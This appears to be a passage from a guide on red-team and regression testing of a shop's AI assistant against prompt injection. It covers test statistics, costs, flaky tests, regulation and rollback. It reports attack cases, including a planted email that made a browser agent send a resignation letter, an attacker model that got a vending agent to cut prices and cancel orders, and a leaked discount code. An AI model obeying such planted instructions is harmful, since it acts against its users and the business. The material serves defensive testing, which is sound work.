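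*GPT-Red* describes a similar test of GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets, and all coding tasks, out of this training. The model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test, although some grading errors prevent a perfect score. It scored 100% on human-written attacks from a 2025 competition, so a team that ran only those older attacks might have thought the problem was solved.

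Once the developer has read the failures from a hidden set of attacks and rewritten the prompt to fix them, those attacks have become part of the tuning, and the team needs new ones for the next final check.

### The test environment and production

Matching hashes show that the shop released the prompt it tested, but not that it tested the assistant under the conditions customers create. The test database holds a few tidy, invented orders. In production, new documents arrive after the test, so its result can go out of date even if nobody edits the prompt.

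*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* concludes that single-message tests substantially overestimate security, because a model that refuses once often complies later in the conversation. Attacks on agents can also take many steps. The test by Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's first turn after it read the planted instruction, so it would have missed an attack that took effect later.

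Testing can also make an application look less secure than it is. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked the model alone and note that Google's products add further safeguards around it.

Test results are a better guide to the real system when the simulation is realistic. OpenAI let its attacker model, GPT-Red, practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacker then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. A successful attack in a good simulation is therefore strong evidence of a real weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of security because the simulation may leave out the route that a real attacker would take.

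The shop can make its tests more realistic by taking long conversations from production, removing the personal details and adding an attack at the end. It can also attack a dummy order in the live system, with payments switched off. Some problems will still appear only with real customers. For example, Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code passed several weeks of internal testing before users complained.

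### What a regression suite can show

On the pull request, the developer could defend the narrower claim that the stored refund attacks don't succeed noticeably more often against the new prompt than against the released one. If two of the five successful attacks were the same for both versions, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. She has good evidence against a large rise in these attacks' success rate.

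This claim doesn't require the suite to represent future attacks. It does require a matching configuration, an accurate judge and enough runs, all of which the team can check. Nasr and colleagues' results don't contradict it, because they concern defences meant to resist new attacks.

The narrower claim is useful because old attacks are easy to repeat. A customer who couldn't invent an attack can read about one on a forum and try it after every update. If the shop has fixed the weakness that the attack exploits, a regression test can show the developer when an edit brings it back. She still doesn't know whether the new line has created a weakness that none of the stored attacks would expose.

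### Finding attacks that the suite lacks

The shop needs new attacks to look for such a weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether each attack it discovers works again in independent trials and how much it differs from known attacks. Without the second measure, a team could count rewordings of the same attack as separate discoveries.

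*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a search that runs against the complete application, including its defences. A model reads a ranking of earlier attempts, infers why they scored as they did and what kind of defence is probably active, and writes one new injection. The program plants the injection and counts how many of the users' tasks it hijacks, then adds it to the ranking and repeats the cycle.

When the shop uses such a search to compare two prompts, attacks developed against the new prompt may exploit its particular wording, so they will tend to work better there than on the old one even if the edit did no harm. In the GPT-Red experiments, attacks tailored to one model often failed against others. The developer should run a separate search against each version, with the same number of queries, and compare how many forbidden outcomes each search reaches.

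People can find attacks that programs miss. In a selection of scenarios from *The Attacker Moves Second*, human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attackers have since improved. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from the 2025 competition, though OpenAI cautions that people may still think of kinds of attack the model never produces.

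OpenAI and Google run this search continuously for their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for a browser agent. An attacker model generates an injection, tests the agent's response in a simulator, and revises the injection before submitting it. In one attack, an email planted in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released an update. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

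OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which the company says gives it an advantage over outsiders. Kurakin and colleagues measured this kind of advantage on Gemini. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted attack in 100% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 92% when the attacker could read it.

Google collects attacks from more sources: human and automated red teams, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It reproduces each attack, checks for duplicates and assigns an owner. It then generates variants, sets some aside for validation and runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. If variants of the same attack are in both the training and validation data, the validation will mostly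 test rewordings of attacks used in training.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and neither gives attack success rates before and after an improvement. But they show that neither company relies on a fixed suite alone. The shop can't afford to train its own attacker, but it can copy Google's practice of turning every reported attack into several test cases.

The shop can also rely less on the model's behaviour to prevent the most damaging outcomes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked answers before users saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result applies to known secrets, which a program can search for. A promise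 of a late refund can be worded in countless ways, so the shop still needs the date check in its payment code.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, while the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the guidance from OWASP are voluntary. The three apply to different organisations and call for different evidence.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Evidence it asks for | Does a prompt edit trigger a retest? |
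|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Documented adversarial testing of the model | Not an edit to a customer's application, because the duty concerns the model |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance; protection against manipulation by outsiders | Only if the edit is a "substantial modification" |
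| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Red teaming, including for prompt injection | Not specifically; it suggests regular checks that security measures still work |
| OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection | Developers of LLM applications | Regular penetration tests and simulated attacks | Not specifically |

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Correcting a typo wouldn't normally qualify, but telling a recruitment system that only ranked applicants to start rejecting them probably would. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system meets the rules. Because planned changes don't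 count, a provider could list in its original assessment the prompt edits it expects to make and the tests each must pass.

NIST's profile also suggests reassessing risks after a team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) or adds document retrieval. That suggestion doesn't mention prompt edits, which can change an assistant's behaviour just as much. Zhou warns that in regulated fields such as clinical research, a significant shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator, even if the company's own code hasn't changed.

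An ordinary shopping assistant would normally fall outside both groups in the AI Act. If the shop serves customers in the EU, the Act mainly requires it to make clear to them that they are talking to an AI system. None of these texts requires the shop to rerun its refund attacks when it adds a line to the prompt asking for brief answers.

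## Development speed against assurance

Since none of these texts requires a retest, the shop has to decide how much delay it will accept in exchange for assurance, meaning justified confidence, resting on stated evidence, that the assistant is secure enough for its use. A gate can slow development in several ways:

| Measure of speed | What it counts | What slows it most |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for feedback | Minutes from submitting an edit to seeing the results | Tests on the pull request |
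| Time from edit to release | Hours or days until customers get the new prompt | Release-candidate tests and holds |
| Release frequency | Releases per week | Any test that takes longer than the gap between releases |

A release-candidate test that takes a working day barely affects the developer, who can start on something else, but customers get every edit a day later. It also limits releases to about one a day. Maiorano's team released at roughly that pace, and its 38 gate runs took about four hours in total.

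A team that finds its pre-release tests slow may save up prompt edits and test them together. This reduces the number of test runs, but if 1% of edits are harmful, a batch of ten has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one harmful edit. If the batch fails, the result doesn't show which edit to remove.

### The time and money budget

To detect a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 6%, the shop needs 376 independent runs per version, as calculated earlier. At the six seconds per test that Maiorano measured, the budget looks like this:

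| | New version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 376 | 752 |
| Time in sequence | 38 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Time with 20 parallel workers | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cost at the prices assumed below | $4.50 | $9 |

Parallel workers save time but not money, because the number of model calls stays the same. They can't shorten a single conversation, so a test with ten customer messages still takes about a minute. Providers limit simultaneous requests, and Maiorano lists these limits among the causes of slow responses. In that study, runs with slower responses tended to have lower task success, which Maiorano attributes to timeouts and retries, so the shop should add workers only while the error count doesn't rise.

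The cost depends on the provider's prices, which vary widely between models. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an attack with 3,000 input tokens, mostly the system prompt and tool descriptions, and 300 output tokens costs 0.9 cents. A judge at the same prices, with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, adds 0.3 cents.

At 1.2 cents per attack, the comparison on a pull request costs less than a few minutes of a developer's time. The nightly run makes 716 attacks in each of 20 categories on each of two versions. That is 28,640 attacks, which cost about $344 a night, or over $10,000 a month. Running it weekly would cut this to about $1,500 a month, but the shop might then take a week to notice a silent model update.

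Using a model at a tenth of the price would cut the cost of the comparison from $9 to about $1, but the shop would be testing a different system. Litvak's phishing experiment showed that the same wording can help one model and harm another, so an edit that is harmless on the cheap model may be harmful on the one customers use. So many attacks may also succeed against a weak model under both prompts that a real regression is hard to see. The cheap model is good enough for the ten quick attacks in the editor.

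The shop could also halve the bill by saving the old prompt's results and running only the new one. It would then lose the same-session comparison and reuse the same sampling error every time. If the true rate is 2% but the saved run recorded 1%, every later edit will be compared with a rate that is too low, and the shop will get repeated false alarms from that one error. Saved results are safest when they are used for a short period, with a dated model version, and when the old prompt is rerun before anyone rejects an edit.

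### When developers act on a warning

A test result helps only if the developer acts on it, and experience with ordinary software suggests that this depends partly on timing. Facebook's Infer, which looks for bugs by analysing code without running it, at first ran nightly over the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to suitable developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer began to comment on edits during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, though an earlier Facebook announcement put the figure at around 80%.

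Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report about last week's code forces them to stop their current work and remember what they did, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the edit. The nightly reports also often reached people who had nothing to do with the code.

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the nightly results went to a dashboard that few engineers visited. During a company-wide week devoted to the warnings in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and fixed 640, or 16%.

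These cases don't isolate the effect of timing, because the nightly reports included old bugs in code that was already in use. Developers surveyed by Sadowski and colleagues considered 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the repository. Earlier tests and reviews had probably removed the serious bugs, so the old warnings may have been less worth fixing as well as late. The shop's nightly run mostly covers edits from the day before, so it should do better than a dashboard of old bugs if each alarm goes to the person who made the edit.

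Google tolerates fewer false alarms from checks that disrupt work more. A check that stops the build must have none, while one that comments during code review may have up to 10%. Google counts a warning as a false alarm if the developer takes no useful action, even if the warning is correct. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning, and the team responsible switches off any check that gets too many "Not useful" clicks until its author improves it. Sadowski and colleagues admit they chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though it seems to suit developers.

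Google's 10% limit is a share of all warnings, while the 5% false alarm rate of the shop's tests is a share of harmless edits, so the two can't be compared directly. If 1% of 10,000 edits are harmful and the tests catch 80% of those, the 100 harmful edits set off 80 alarms and the 9,900 harmless ones set off 495. About 86% of the alarms are then false, and Google would have switched the check off.

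To meet Google's 10% limit, the shop would have to lower its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, which would take many more runs. If it acted only on alarms that a second, independent test confirmed, the share of alarms that are false would fall to about 28%, but detection would fall to 64%, as calculated earlier. Running the full comparison only on edits rated high risk helps more. If 10% of those edits are harmful, 36% of the alarms from a single test are false.

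An alarm's wording also affects whether developers believe it. One Google check correctly warned about a formatting function that accepts only one type of placeholder, but roughly once a week developers complained that the warning was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team added an explanation to the message. A red-team result needs an explanation even more, because a bug finder points to a line of code that the developer can inspect, whereas a rise from 2% to 6% is only a statistic. The shop's report should show her the counts and a conversation in which the model granted a late refund with the new prompt but refused it with the old one.

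### Flaky tests and attacks that sometimes work

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Because there were so many false signals, developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it.

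The developer interviews in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) show how this damages trust. One developer had worked on a project whose tests failed for the first five days of each month because of a date-handling error. During those days, nobody could be sure that new work wasn't breaking anything. The shop would have the same problem if a test order aged past the 30-day limit, which is another reason to fix the test date.

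The usual remedy for a flaky test is to rerun it when it fails. In *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, Leinen, Elsner and colleagues compared the costs of rerunning and investigating failures in a commercial project with about 30 developers. An automatic rerun cost 0.02 cents, while a failure that a person had to investigate cost $5.67, assuming pay of $150 an hour because they couldn't publish the company's real rates. Flaky tests still took up at least 2.5% of the developers' time. The company responded by rerunning each failed test up to five times and reviewing the worst flaky tests every week.

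This remedy is dangerous for red-team tests. With an ordinary flaky test, the team wants to ignore the variation, but in a red-team test the variation reflects the attack's success rate, which the shop is trying to measure. Google's developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. The translation attack that revealed the shop's discount code worked in 28% of attempts, so under Google's rule the test would have reported the leak only about 2% of the time. With five reruns, it would have reported the leak about once in 2,000 tests. The shop should retry only after technical errors, such as a server that doesn't answer, and count every completed attempt.

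Even in ordinary software, some flaky test failures are caused by real defects in the product. Leinen and colleagues examined 197 repairs of flaky tests and found that a quarter of them changed the product, sometimes along with the test.

Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that failed at the same time, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. The shop should expect something similar when a provider's service degrades or the judge misgrades a new style of answer. If eight categories raise alarms at once, the developer should look for a shared cause, which may be her own edit, before reading the conversations one by one.

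### When a gate pays for itself

Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, start from the principle that the benefit of a testing technique must outweigh its cost. For a release gate, this means

h × d × L > C + (1 − h) × f × I

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of edits that are harmful | 1% |
| d | Share of harmful edits that the gate detects | 80% |
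| L | Loss avoided by catching a harmful edit | $50,000 |
| C | Cost of delay for each edit | $20 |
| f | Share of harmless edits that set off an alarm | 5% |
| I | Cost of investigating a false alarm | $200 |

The left side is 0.01 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $400 per edit. The right side is $20 plus 0.99 × 0.05 × $200, or about $30, so the gate is worthwhile. If a harmful edit would cost the shop only $2,000, the benefit falls to $16 and the gate loses money. The gate breaks even when a harmful edit costs about $3,700.

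The assumed $20 for delay equals eight minutes of a developer's time at $150 an hour. Waiting while both versions ran in sequence would cost about $188. With 20 workers, the wait would cost about $9 and the model calls another $9, which together come close to $20. The number of workers can therefore determine whether the gate saves more than it costs for edits with moderate risks.

The cost of a false alarm is harder to estimate. Leinen and colleagues' figure of $5.67 covers an average of 2 minutes and 16 seconds to find out why a test run failed. It leaves out the time a developer needs to get back into her work, and the company's developers thought it was, if anything, too low. Finding and fixing the underlying cause takes far longer. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes a tool that repairs flaky tests automatically and reports a survey in which eight of 19 developers estimated that the tool saved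 them at least a day per test. Those estimates may be generous because the developers liked the tool. If a false alarm took the shop's developer a full day, it would cost $1,200, and the gate would save money only for losses above about $9,900.

The share of harmful edits is the least certain value, because few teams make enough changes to measure it. If the shop made 200 edits in a year and none was harmful, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%. If a harmful edit would cost $50,000, the gate pays for itself as long as at least one edit in about 1,300 is harmful, so the shop can be fairly confident in using it without knowing the exact share. It can't be that confident if the loss would be $5,000.

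The 80% detection rate is also optimistic, because it applies to a rise from 2% to 6% in the success rate of attacks the shop has stored. If half of all harmful edits open a weakness that no stored attack uses, the gate detects only 40% of harmful edits, and the $400 benefit falls to $200.

An average loss of $50,000 per harmful edit could mean that each one costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and one costs $5 million. The formula gives the same result for both, but only the second would ruin a small company. Such a company should block outcomes that could ruin it, even when the average loss doesn't justify the expense of blocking them.

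The formula also counts delay only as lost working time, but when the edit is a security fix, customers stay exposed to the old fault while the tests run.

### Block, warn or release gradually

A team can use its test results to block a change or only to warn the developer. It can also release the change to a few users first and roll it back if something goes wrong. Tafreshipour and colleagues rarely found usable tests in the open-source projects they studied, so many open-source teams may do none of these.

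The invented values above also allow a comparison of these approaches. A few more assumptions are necessary:

- With warnings only, developers don't wait for the tests, and they act on half of the alarms.
- A gradual release starts with 5% of customers. Monitoring catches 60% of harmful edits at that stage, when they have done 5% of the possible damage.
- Monitoring costs $10 per edit.

The table shows the expected cost per edit, including the damage from harmful edits that get through.

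| Approach | $2,000 loss | $50,000 loss that grows with the number of customers | $50,000 loss that is complete after one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Warn only | $17 | $305 | $305 |
| Block every failing change | $34 | $130 | $130 |
| Gradual release | $19 | $225 | $510 |
| Block, then gradual release | $42 | $83 | $140 |

Warning is cheapest for small losses, though it saves only $3 compared with doing nothing. Blocking is better for large losses. For a $50,000 loss, warning would match blocking only if developers acted on about 95% of the alarms, which is unlikely when most of them are false. Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings so consistently that the company stopped showing them. It now presents each finding as either an error or a comment in code review.

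Engineers are even less likely to act on a warning that arrives after the merge. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where an important signal could get lost among noisy ones. Some spent hours debugging a problem that turned out to be noise.

Warnings are still a sensible way to introduce a test. For the first month, the shop could let a new test warn without blocking and record how many of its alarms were right. The shop could then use a measured false alarm rate in the formula instead of the invented 5%. Google also fixes every existing case of a problem before it lets a new check stop the build. The shop should do the same with its blocked outcomes, or the first edit checked against the new rule will fail because of an old fault.

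The argument for gradual release is that customers do things no test includes, and a failure does less damage when few of them are exposed to it. This approach works best for failures that are easy to see, such as Grok's antisemitic posts.

Successful attacks are rarer and harder to notice, so the 60% detection rate in the table is too high for them. If ten of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are refund attacks, a release to 5% of customers will receive one every two days on average. At a success rate of 6%, the first late refund would take about a month on average to occur, and the shop would probably have extended the release to everyone long before then. A gradual release can't replace the red-team tests in this case, because the tests make 376 attempts in two minutes and the limited release would take about two years to receive as many.

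### What rollback can't undo

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version that worked, is easy for software that runs on a company's own servers. Sadowski and colleagues note that Google can replace a faulty production service relatively easily, compared with applications that it has to ship to users. A system prompt is also on the server, so the shop can switch back within minutes if it has kept the earlier prompt, tools and model. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can restore the prompt but not the behaviour it tested.

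Rolling back a prompt changes only what the assistant does afterward. Suppose a gradual release gives the new prompt to one customer in 20, and the assistant reveals the discount code to one of them. A rollback stops the assistant from revealing the code again, but that customer still knows it. If they have posted it on a forum, everyone who reads the forum can use it, including customers who never had the new version. This is why the last column of the table shows no benefit from the small first group.

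Cancelling the discount code or replacing a password limits later misuse, but it doesn't recover the discounts customers have already claimed. Other secrets can't be cancelled or replaced after they leak, such as a customer's address that reaches a stranger or a company's instructions that a competitor copies.

Rolling back a prompt may not undo what the assistant has already done. If the assistant can issue refunds, a rollback won't return the money, and the shop may have to honour promises that the faulty version made. In conversations that began under the faulty prompt, the model still receives the earlier messages along with the restored prompt, so it may repeat an earlier promise of a late refund. After a rollback, the shop should end open conversations or have a person check them.

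The choice between finishing the tests before release and releasing gradually should depend as much on whether the damage can be reversed as on its size. Edits that could expose private data or trigger payments should have to pass the tests before any customer sees them, because neither monitoring nor rollback can undo a data leak. If a change of tone passes the small core suite, a gradual release is a reasonable way to find complaints and awkward answers that the tests missed.

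Emergencies need a faster process. If the live prompt is already causing harm, the quickest safe response is usually to return to the last version that passed testing. That version needs no new comparison if the model and tools have not changed. If no such version exists, the developer can run the static checks and the tests for blocked outcomes, release the repair, and complete the remaining tests afterwards. She should set a deadline for those tests and name the person who will read the results.
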